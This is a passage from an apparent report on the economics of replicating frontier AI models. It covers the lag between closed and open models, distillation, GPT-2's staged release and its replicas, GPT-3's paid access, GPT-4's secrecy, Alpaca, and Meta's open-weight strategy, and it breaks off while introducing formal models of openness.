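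Mozilla also estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the time horizons that the evaluation group METR publishes. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Mozilla found that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling. The best closed model should therefore handle tasks 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. Mozilla estimated that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in under a year if both trends held. However, Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and evidence from other benchmarks suggests that open models won't catch up that soon.

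An analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag between closed and open models had been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 brought it to its lowest point. The analysts set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview was released on 12 September 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, so the lag is 4.3 months for every threshold where o1-preview was the first closed model to cross and R1 the first open one. The analysts dated each lag to the open model's release so that they didn't have to guess when open models would cross the remaining thresholds.

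Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, where developers can see the questions, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. If the private figure is right, public benchmarks understate the gap by nearly half. The two figures probably differ because some open developers train on material close to the public tests or adjust their models until the scores go up.

The private figure may be too high. Testers often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can make a model perform worse. Closed labs have also been able to see some private test questions. OpenAI had access to parts of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and testers expose some questions whenever they send them to a closed model's API. The analysts also had to discard thresholds where an important model had never taken the test. They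 left many of those judgements to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and sometimes overruled it. A range of 5 to 9 months for general capability would fit most of this evidence.

Open models trail by similar margins on narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reported in October 2026 that they were 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities, meaning finding and exploiting flaws in software. A month earlier it put the lag on a furniture assembly test at about 7 months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a cyber lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. The low end comes from short tasks, where the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and the high end from longer simulated attacks, where it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10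 months for earlier open models.

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag between countries, with Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 and the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most managers in the 1987 survey expected duplicating a major new product to take one to three years. The average lags are all under a year, and only the 14-month maximum falls within that range.

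*Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a rival who learned a closed model's methods on the day of release would still have to train for perhaps three months. Once the lag between a model's release and a rival matching it is close to the length of a training run, cheaper replication lets more companies keep pace but does little to shorten the lag.

### Why the price of use is a poor guide

The most visible sign of falling costs is the price customers pay. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about 3-fold a year. Other estimates are much higher, mainly because they track the price per token at a given benchmark score. In one such estimate, covering models from 2022 to 2025, the median decline is 37-fold a year and the weighted average is 82-fold.

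Price per token is misleading when newer models use more tokens. A reasoning model might cost half as much per token but use ten times as many, making each answer five times as expensive. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) instead measured the total price of reaching a given benchmark score, and found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for frontier models. When they looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on profit margins, and adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price still fell by a factor of about 3 per year.

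That remaining figure is the best price-based estimate to compare with catch-up progress, but it still measures the cost of running an already trained model. A company can cut its prices by accepting a smaller margin or writing better serving software, and neither makes the model easier to copy. DeepSeek raised its list price for output by between 2.3 and 4.6 times in August 2026, but this did not raise anyone's cost of training a comparable model. The newer of Alibaba's two models took a tenth as much computation to train as the older one, but it is more expensive to run because it uses many more tokens at about the same price per token.

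Price does matter for two kinds of copying. Someone who downloads a model's weights pays for little besides running it, and a rival who distils a model buys its answers by the token. The steep falls in token prices help distillation less than they might seem to, because they apply to older levels of capability and a rival wants answers from the newest model.

### Copies that match only on paper

Distillation makes replication look cheaper than it is, because a student model can match its teacher on one test and fall well short on another. DeepSeek published results for smaller models it trained on R1's outputs, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares those results. Model size here means the number of weights active for each token.

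| Model | Active weights | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student is a fifth of its teacher's size and scores nearly as well on MATH, but its GPQA score is almost a third lower. Judging by MATH alone, distillation would appear to cut the pre-training computation needed to match a model by several orders of magnitude. Judging by GPQA, the reduction would appear to be only severalfold. Epoch guesses that it is also severalfold across a broad set of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing power but not close it. How much of the recent catching up came from distillation is disputed.

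Some researchers leave distilled models out of estimates of progress, because the cost of training the student doesn't include the cost of training the teacher. That is reasonable for measuring how fast methods improve. Estimates of replication cost should include distilled models, though, because a rival pays only for the teacher's answers, which makes distillation one of the cheapest ways to copy a model. Including them does make the measured cost depend on the leader's behaviour. If the leader stopped selling access or hid its reasoning traces, matching its model would cost more, even though rivals knew as much about training as before.

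Unreleased models, on the other hand, make the measured lag shorter than a lab's real lead. Every lag described above starts on the day a closed model became available, and the lab may have had it for months by then. If a lab finishes a model in January, releases it in April and sees an open rival match it in August, the measured lag is four months but the lab's real lead was seven. Labs can also sell their best models only to selected customers, which keeps the models off public tests and prevents rivals from distilling them.

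The relevant lag depends on how a lab uses its lead. A lab that mainly sells access starts to profit from a model at release, so the public lag is the right one to use in the disclosure rule. A lab that uses its newest model to speed up its own research starts to benefit as soon as training ends, so the public figures understate how much it would give away by publishing the weights.

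## 2019–2022: GPT-2's staged release, its replicas, and the move to paid access

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is an early test of whether a lab gives up secrecy once outsiders can copy its model. The company announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published a paper on it, but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of all but the smallest version. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

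*Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis, draws on interviews with OpenAI staff and with people who copied GPT-2. A senior member of OpenAI recalled being told not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. The same person called the decision partly symbolic, because staff expected riskier models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to holding some back. In January 2019, Google researchers wrote that a related architecture might generate realistic long articles. OpenAI's staff concluded that Google was doing similar work and would play down the risks, so they wanted their announcement to raise the subject first.

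### Four releases in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Weights released | Released with them |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for training detectors |
| 20 August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing unreleased models with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

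OpenAI planned to watch how people used each model before it released a larger one, an approach it named "staged release" in May. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, sorts possible abusers into unskilled people, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. To track the first two groups, staff monitored public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code, and the talk had declined by mid-May. They could see little of what state-backed groups were doing, and admitted that such groups might be misusing language models undetected.

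Researchers at four institutions also studied the larger models under contract. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, while the company thought a working system might need 99.9 percent.

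### Copies by students and companies

Anyone with the paper, enough web text and enough computing power could try to replicate GPT-2. OpenAI acknowledged this in February but argued that withholding the weights would limit who could release a copy first and give researchers time to discuss the question. By 20 August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

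A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced a similar model called Grover in late May, having started in April. They trained it on news articles to write a fake story matching a given headline and web address. Test readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team released the training code and smaller versions, and gave the largest to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that withholding such models was the greater danger, because researchers need them to build defences. In September the team released the largest version publicly, reasoning that other large models were already public and one more would do little harm.

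Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had trained a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and would publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him otherwise. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated the project took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him the chips through a free programme for researchers. He told Shevlane that the computing was worth about $43,000, the same as Karpathy later estimated for OpenAI's own run.

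OpenAI staff spent an hour explaining the risks to Leahy, but he still planned to publish. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then persuaded him to withhold the model. Shlegeris argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that researchers needed a custom of respecting one another's safety concerns before anyone built something dangerous. Leahy did not want to be remembered as the first person to break that custom.

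Publishing Leahy's copy would probably have changed little, because it was weaker than the smallest model OpenAI had already released, according to a later correction to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong discussion of the case. In an *Addendum* to his posts, Leahy admitted that he had let training text mix with his test text, which made the model look better than it was. He had also guessed at details that OpenAI's paper left out, such as how to join documents together. The weak result suggests that the paper described most of the method but not all of it.

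The first downloadable model of roughly GPT-2's full ability appeared on 22 August, 27 weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2* how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling made it. The students adapted Grover's code to GPT-2's training objective and kept most of its settings. They trained the model on web pages linked from Reddit posts with more than three upvotes, after removing Wikipedia, near-duplicates and very short texts. It predicted unseen text slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version.

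Gokaslan and Cohen put the cost of training their replica at about $50,000. Google had given them about $500,000 worth of computing, which they used to train ten versions, and the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient copier could do it for under $10,000. These figures differ according to how much experimenting they include. Cost did little to stop people with a sponsor, and it has since fallen below $50 for a model of the same ability.

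Gokaslan's explanation for Google's generosity was that GPT-2 was good advertising for its AI chips, because for a while it was much easier to train such a model on them than on Nvidia's. In August Nvidia published code for training even larger models on its chips, but kept the weights of its own 8.3-billion-parameter model private. In Teece's terms, each firm's chips were a complementary asset that became more valuable when people copied another lab's model.

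Hugging Face, which then made a chatbot, and the Israeli firm AI21 Labs both said they would hold back their larger models while OpenAI did, though AI21 thought OpenAI overestimated the risk. The senior OpenAI member told Shevlane that Nvidia withheld its weights to avoid bad publicity. But in September Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that could write in a chosen style, including that of a Reddit page devoted to conspiracy theories. By Shevlane's estimate, staged release kept a model like the full GPT-2 from malicious users for four to seven months. This was longer than other developers needed to copy the model, because some of them held back their own models.

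### Did the copies cause the full release?

In the November report, Solaiman and colleagues argued that secrecy could no longer work once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, because motivated people could reproduce the results anyway. However, their conclusion gives other reasons for the full release: the useful applications they had seen, the minimal evidence of planned misuse, the research on detection and bias, and the cautious behaviour of other developers.

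The timing suggests that the copies did not trigger the full release. On 20 August, two days before the Brown students published their model, OpenAI announced that it expected to release the full model in a few months. OpenAI then waited another 75 days after the students' release, with an equivalent model already free to download. If it had simply been reacting to copies, it would have had little reason to wait. In its November announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August and said it had kept to its original plan in order to provide a complete test of staged release.

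However, the senior member of OpenAI admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision. OpenAI had also been talking to replicators before August, so the knowledge that GPT-2 was easy to copy may have shaped the plan itself, though the surviving evidence doesn't show how much.

OpenAI would probably have released the full model in 2019 even without the copies, provided it found no serious misuse, and the copies probably removed its main reason to stop. In August the company had reserved the right to change its plan if a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model gave it cause. Once OpenGPT-2 and CTRL had been released, withholding the full model would have protected almost nobody. Years later, in a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI said that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to release the weights, though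 it had an interest in presenting its decision that way.

The disclosure rule set out earlier does little to explain the nine-month delay. OpenAI sold no access to language models in 2019, so the monthly value of its lead, *m*, was close to zero, and it had almost no profit to lose from disclosure or replication. It delayed because of the expected harm, which lowered *B*, the benefit of disclosure. Easy replication reduced that harm, because people who wanted to misuse such a model could get one elsewhere.

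### GPT-3 and paid access

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. On 11 June the company announced that outsiders could use it through an API, starting with a free two-month private trial (The Next Web, *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API*, 2020). In September OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company the year before, for use in Microsoft's own products. By early 2022 anyone in an approved country could sign up, and $1 bought very roughly 10,000 words of input or output from the largest model.

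OpenAI never released the weights. On its website, it gave three reasons for choosing an API. The first was that selling access would help pay for its research. The second was that few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves, so hosting them would let smaller firms benefit. The third was misuse. The company said it could cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, whereas nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be harmful.

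Paid access gave OpenAI some control over misuse. It reviewed applications before launch and used software to look for forbidden uses. In April 2021 its monitoring showed that players of a text adventure game built on GPT-3 were generating sexual stories about children, and OpenAI made the game's developers add a filter. But the controls had large gaps. A student at Berkeley without access got a friend to run his prompts, and one of the resulting self-help posts reached the top of the forum Hacker News without OpenAI noticing. Control also lasts only while the weights stay private. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before a planned release of the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

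OpenAI listed money first among its reasons for the API, but the API did not begin as a business. Shevlane's senior source dated it to January 2020, when researchers wanted an easier way for colleagues to try the model. Staff soon realised that it might sell, and that sales would help the relationship with Microsoft. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that some outside observers also linked secrecy to commercial value, noting that it arrived when the models became economically useful. Microsoft's licence strengthened the incentive to withhold the weights, since Microsoft would have gained little from a licence to a model that its competitors could download.

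OpenAI published most of GPT-3's method. The paper gives the architecture, the number of weights, the sources of the training text and the proportions in which OpenAI mixed them, although *The Rise of Open Weights*, a history of open models by the consultancy Scott Logic, states that the company released none of the technical details. Staff had worried that the paper would encourage others to build very large models, so they delayed it by some months and deliberately made it long and dull. They also feared that another group would publish first if they waited longer. Leahy, by then an AI researcher, thought that the paper did nearly all the damage, because it showed everyone that making models larger worked.

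### Two years to an open copy

GPT-2 and GPT-3 both had a public paper and private weights, but training GPT-3 took well over a hundred times as many arithmetic operations, at an estimated cost of about $4 million. Outsiders took just over six months to publish an equivalent of GPT-2 and about two years to publish anything close to GPT-3.

The table below lists the main open attempts. The two test scores come from HELM, a Stanford project that tested many models under the same conditions in late 2022. HellaSwag is the passage-ending test used in Karpathy's 2024 run, and MMLU is a set of exam questions on which random guessing scores 25 percent.

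| Model and release date | Weights | Training operations (approx.) | Months after GPT-3 | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ | | 78% | 42% |
| GPT-J, June 2021 | 6 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 12 | 66% | 25% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | 20 billion | 6 × 10²² | 20 | 72% | 28% |
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | 175 billion | 4 × 10²³ | 23 | 79% | 32% |
| BLOOM, July 2022 | 176 billion | 4 × 10²³ | 25 | 74% | 30% |

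Volunteers at EleutherAI, a research collective that Leahy helped to lead, made GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. Meta made OPT-175B and gave its weights only to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use. BigScience, a project of more than a thousand researchers, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM covered 46 human languages, which partly explains its weaker English scores.

The lag depends on the test. OPT-175B matched GPT-3 on HellaSwag after 23 months, but none of the four came close on MMLU, so the lag on that test was longer than 25 months. Size and computing power were evidently not enough, since OPT-175B and BLOOM at least matched GPT-3 in both. Differences in the data probably account for much of the shortfall. The GPT-3 paper named the sources of its training data but did not include the text or the filter OpenAI used to choose good web pages.

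Leahy's experience with both models shows that GPT-3 was harder to copy than GPT-2. He described copying GPT-2 as plugging parts together, which one student could do. GPT-3 was too large to fit on one chip, so copying it meant splitting it across many machines and keeping them working in step. EleutherAI managed this with what Leahy called five to ten good engineers, building on code that Microsoft and Nvidia had published. Meta's team had far more money, but hardware failures still forced them to restart OPT-175B's training by hand at least 35 times in two months.

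Chips were the tighter limit. Google's free programme, which had been enough for GPT-2, could not spare enough chips for a model of GPT-3's size, and by December 2020 EleutherAI was ready to give up. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, then offered free use of its chips in exchange for help deciding what hardware to buy. The deal followed the same logic as Google's gifts in 2019. By April 2021 a global shortage was delaying CoreWeave's orders, so EleutherAI had to wait for the chips.

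The size of the models also made the open copies less useful. When EleutherAI released a model with 2.7 billion weights, about a sixty-fifth of GPT-3's size, users complained that they could not run it. Leahy estimated that the hardware to run GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Releasing GPT-3's weights in 2020 would therefore have ended OpenAI's lead at once only over rivals with that hardware, whereas under the disclosure rule a release ends the lead over everyone at once.

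Well-funded companies caught up much sooner than the open projects did. Huawei researchers described a Chinese-language model with up to 200 billion weights in April 2021, 11 months after the GPT-3 paper. AI21 Labs began selling access to a model of GPT-3's size that August, 14 months after the paper, and DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia described larger models before the end of the year. None of these companies released the weights of its largest model. So about half of the two-year lag was due to the difficulty of copying GPT-3, and much of the rest was because those who had copied it chose to keep or sell the result. OpenAI's business may have influenced that choice, since it had shown that customers would pay. AI21's terms of use resembled OpenAI's so closely that in places AI21's name linked to OpenAI's charter.

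### What the lead was worth

Staff at OpenAI guessed the lag fairly well. The senior member told Shevlane that the protection GPT-3 got from its computing cost was "tiny" and would last a year at best. If the lag is taken as 12 months without disclosure and zero with it, the rule implies that OpenAI should have released the weights only if the benefits exceeded 12 times the value of a month's lead.

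That value was small at first. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue for all of 2022 at about $30 million. Even if all of it had been profit and had depended on the lead, a 12-month lead would have been worth $30 million, and less in 2020, when the API was new. Releasing the weights might have been worth as much by making OpenAI more attractive to researchers and developers, so revenue at the time did not by itself clearly justify keeping them private.

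The comparison looks much less close with expected revenue. Reuters reported in December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, that OpenAI was telling investors to expect $200 million in revenue in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. By the same calculation, a 12-month lead would be worth up to $200 million in 2023 and up to $1 billion in 2024. Microsoft's investment also shows that OpenAI's backers were paying for future sales long before the API earned much.

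It is hard to say how much the longer replication lag contributed to the change in OpenAI's release policy between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Between 2019 and 2020 the model became harder to copy, OpenAI began selling access, and the API let it offer a model while still policing its use. All three favoured keeping the weights private. Fear of misuse alone is a weak explanation, since OpenAI had just monitored GPT-2 for nine months and found little harm, although GPT-3 was more capable and the company could reasonably have expected worse. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team at the time, revisited the GPT-2 decision. Clark took from financial trading the lesson that people can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it correctly.

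## 2023–2024: closed frontier models and free weights from challengers

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and disclosed much less about it than it had about GPT-3. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model only as a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) trained to predict text using public and licensed data, then trained further with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation and training method, and how it built the dataset. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", and planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

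### Why OpenAI stopped publishing its methods

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and then its chief scientist, said competition mattered more than safety in the company's decision to close its models. He told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2023) that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate GPT-4 quickly. He told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason", but would become one when models made it easy to cause great harm (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). A month later, an interviewer at Stanford asked him whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or because it needed money from Microsoft. He answered that models were not yet capable enough for safety to drive the decision, and that the field was in "the competitive phase" (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023).

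GPT-4 is a fairly clear case of a lab hiding its methods so that competitors would take longer to copy its work. Sutskever had little reason to invent a commercial motive, since the safety motive made OpenAI look better.

OpenAI may also have had a legal motive for hiding its training data. Some people suggested to Vincent that it feared copyright claims over the text, because artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators. Sutskever replied that training data is technology, and that OpenAI hid it for much the same reason it hid the number of weights. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

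Critics mostly argued that secrecy would make GPT-4 less safe to use. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people could not judge where the model would fail without knowing its training data, and compared it to a self-driving car trained without snow. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had a right to keep commercial secrets but thought the secrecy set a bad precedent, because outside researchers would struggle to suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but did not want individual companies making such decisions alone.

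Sutskever agreed that outside study of models would help people develop safeguards, and said OpenAI gave some research institutions access for that purpose. But he said the company had been "flat out" wrong to favour openness at first, and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on the wrong side of history on this question, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025).

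It is hard to tell how much the secrecy delayed rivals. After OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, well-funded companies took 11 to 14 months to describe or sell models of GPT-3's size. OpenAI published no comparable paper on GPT-4, and Anthropic took almost 12 months to release Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. The lags were similar, but rivals had much more money and motivation in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how many customers there were. With a full description of GPT-4, they might have finished sooner.

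Rivals also lacked feedback from ChatGPT's users, which they could not have gotten from a paper. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that the company had used this feedback to refine GPT-4. ChatGPT's large user base was a complementary asset in Teece's sense, and it kept its value whether or not OpenAI published its methods.

### The LLaMA leak and a $600 imitation

While OpenAI was withholding its methods, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Meta published the code and training details and offered the weights to approved researchers and officials. According to Björkegren, the weights leaked on 3 March, and Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down.

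LLaMA mattered because it performed well for its size. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most tests. The open copies of GPT-3 described earlier had needed hardware that few people owned, but a hobbyist could run the smaller LLaMA models on one or two graphics cards.

LLaMA only continued whatever text it received, and was poor at following instructions. In mid-March a Stanford group showed how cheaply an outsider could fix that by using OpenAI's model as a teacher. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe the steps:

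1. They took 175 instructions with answers that people had written for an earlier project.
2. They put some of these into prompts for text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model descended from GPT-3, and had it write new instructions and answers. This gave them 52,000 distinct examples for under $500, or about one cent each.
3. They trained the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on those examples for three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, at a cost of under $100.
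4. The five student authors compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

The tie surprised Taori and colleagues, who warned that their test was small and not very diverse. They also found that Alpaca invented facts more often than its teacher. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

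Alpaca's $600 covers only the last stage of the work. Meta reported using about 82,000 chip-hours to train the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, which would cost around $340,000 at the rental price the Stanford group paid, not counting Meta's experiments. Alpaca therefore shows how little it cost to imitate a chatbot once someone else had given away the base model.

Meta licensed LLaMA for non-commercial use only, and OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, so the Stanford group limited Alpaca to academic research. They published the recipe, data and training code, arguing that the recipe was so simple that releasing the data and code added little risk. They asked Meta for guidance about releasing the weights. The group soon took down the public demonstration, citing hosting costs and weak content filters, but others could already repeat the work from the published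 materials.

### What the imitators copied

Some people in the industry concluded that closed labs would soon have no advantage. Two months after Alpaca, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley (2023) tested this more rigorously than a small panel's preferences could. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they trained copies of ChatGPT from three base models: the full GPT-2 and the LLaMA versions with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They collected most of their training data free from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, and varied the amount from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

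Crowd workers rated the copies highly. About 70 of them compared answers to 255 new prompts, and they preferred the best copy or saw no difference about 70 percent of the time. The group left out programming prompts and prompts in other languages because the workers could not reliably judge them.

In automatic tests, however, training on the broad set of conversations did not improve the copies' scores on any of the knowledge, coding or problem-solving benchmarks that Gudibande and colleagues tried, and sometimes lowered them. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

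| Training data added to LLaMA | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

For the last row, the group had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test. Training on this narrow set closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT.

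The copies fooled the crowd workers by imitating ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13 percent of the time. The copy with the most training data did so 81 percent of the time, close to the 83 percent for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. The copies also became less toxic because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline offensive requests.

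Gudibande and colleagues concluded that most of a model's ability comes from pre-training, and that a rival with a much weaker base model can't make up the difference by buying answers. They cautioned that ChatGPT might have seen some test questions in training, and that they had used only simple ways of collecting data and learning from it.

Later work partly supported them. Microsoft researchers trained Orca, a 13-billion-weight LLaMA model, on millions of answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that explained the reasoning step by step. In June 2023 they reported that Orca matched ChatGPT on a set of hard reasoning problems, where earlier imitators had scored about half as high. More data and better explanations had evidently transferred some real ability. But the uneven scores of DeepSeek's distilled models, given earlier, still fit the pattern of 2023.

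In 2023 the best free base model was far behind OpenAI's, but Meta, the French company Mistral and Alibaba then released better ones. Each release also made it cheaper to distil the closed models. The Berkeley group had predicted that imitation would work well between developers with equally good base models, because the copier could skip the expensive work of collecting human answers. A lab that gives away its weights can therefore lower the cost of replicating a competitor's model as well as its own.

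### Why Meta gave its models away

In early April 2023 a Google engineer circulated a memo inside the company arguing that Google had "no moat", meaning no lasting protection from competitors, and that OpenAI had none either. Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau. He pointed to outsiders who were improving LLaMA in days for a few hundred dollars, and argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good. He thought Google should publish the weights of its smaller models and learn from what outsiders did with them. He also thought Meta had gained most from the leak, because volunteers were improving its architecture for free.

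Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. The Berkeley results count against its strongest claim, since the cheap copies looked closer to ChatGPT than they were. Google kept its best models closed but released the weights of its smaller Gemma models in 2024, much as Sernau had advised.

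Meta made openness its policy. On 18 July 2023 it released Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, contrasted this decision with OpenAI's. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. That July, Meta released Llama 3.1 and presented its largest version, with 405 billion weights, as a match for the best closed models.

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with the July 2024 release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why Meta could give away its model weights. His first reason was to avoid depending on a supplier. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes him on the need to be sure of "not locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem". His example was Apple, which controls what Meta's apps may do on an iPhone. He called these restrictions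 a major reason for supporting open AI, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*.

He also argued that AI was so competitive that releasing any one model openly would not give rivals a large advantage. This is the argument from a short imitation lag. It applied more strongly to Llama 2 because that model was clearly weaker than GPT-4, so Meta had no lead to give away.

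Zuckerberg's remaining arguments concern Meta's business. Nearly all of Meta's $135 billion revenue in 2023 came from advertising rather than from selling access to models, so free weights did not reduce its revenue. Meta also hoped that outsiders would build tools around Llama and make it cheaper to run. Zuckerberg wrote that the company had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs, because manufacturers then standardised on them. In the terms of the disclosure rule, *m* was close to zero for Meta and *B* was large. Björkegren reports nearly 350 million downloads of Llama by 2024, and cites two studies that found open-weight models 70 to 90 percent cheaper to use than closed ones of similar quality.

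Meta still kept some control over Llama 2. Its licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse. That covered Google, Apple and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but almost everyone else could use the model without asking. Microsoft was also large enough to need permission, but it was Meta's launch partner and sold Llama 2 through its cloud service. Zuckerberg told investors that month that Meta should get a share of what cloud companies earned by reselling the model, though he did not expect much revenue from this soon. Until Llama 3.1, the licence also forbade using Llama's outputs to improve other language models, which guarded against distillation. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, objected that a model with such restrictions did not meet it.

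Meta disclosed less about its methods as it released its weights more openly. The first LLaMA paper listed every source of training text and its size, including a collection of books. In July 2023 a group of writers sued Meta for using pirated copies of their work. The Llama 2 paper, published eleven days later, described the data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. Most of the paper must have been written before the suit, so the suit probably did not cause the change, but the legal risk was already obvious. Replication cost explains the change poorly, because a rival could download the finished model instead of replicating it.

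The case for free weights depended on Meta staying behind the leading labs, or at least not selling what they sold. Meta's policy was less settled by 2026, when it kept one flagship model closed and then promised to open the weights of that model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune (2026).

### Three formal models of openness

Economists and computer scientists have since built formal models of these choices. In each model, the developer chooses the level of openness that maximises its profit, but the models differ in who else is in the market.

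Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, include an incumbent developer, a rival who arrives later, and a deployer. The deployer is a company that adapts a model into a product, as the maker of a coding assistant does. In the first period only the incumbent sells a model. It sets a fee *w*₁, which can be high or low, and a level of openness η₁. The deployer then chooses how much work *Q*₁ to put into adapting the model, at a cost of

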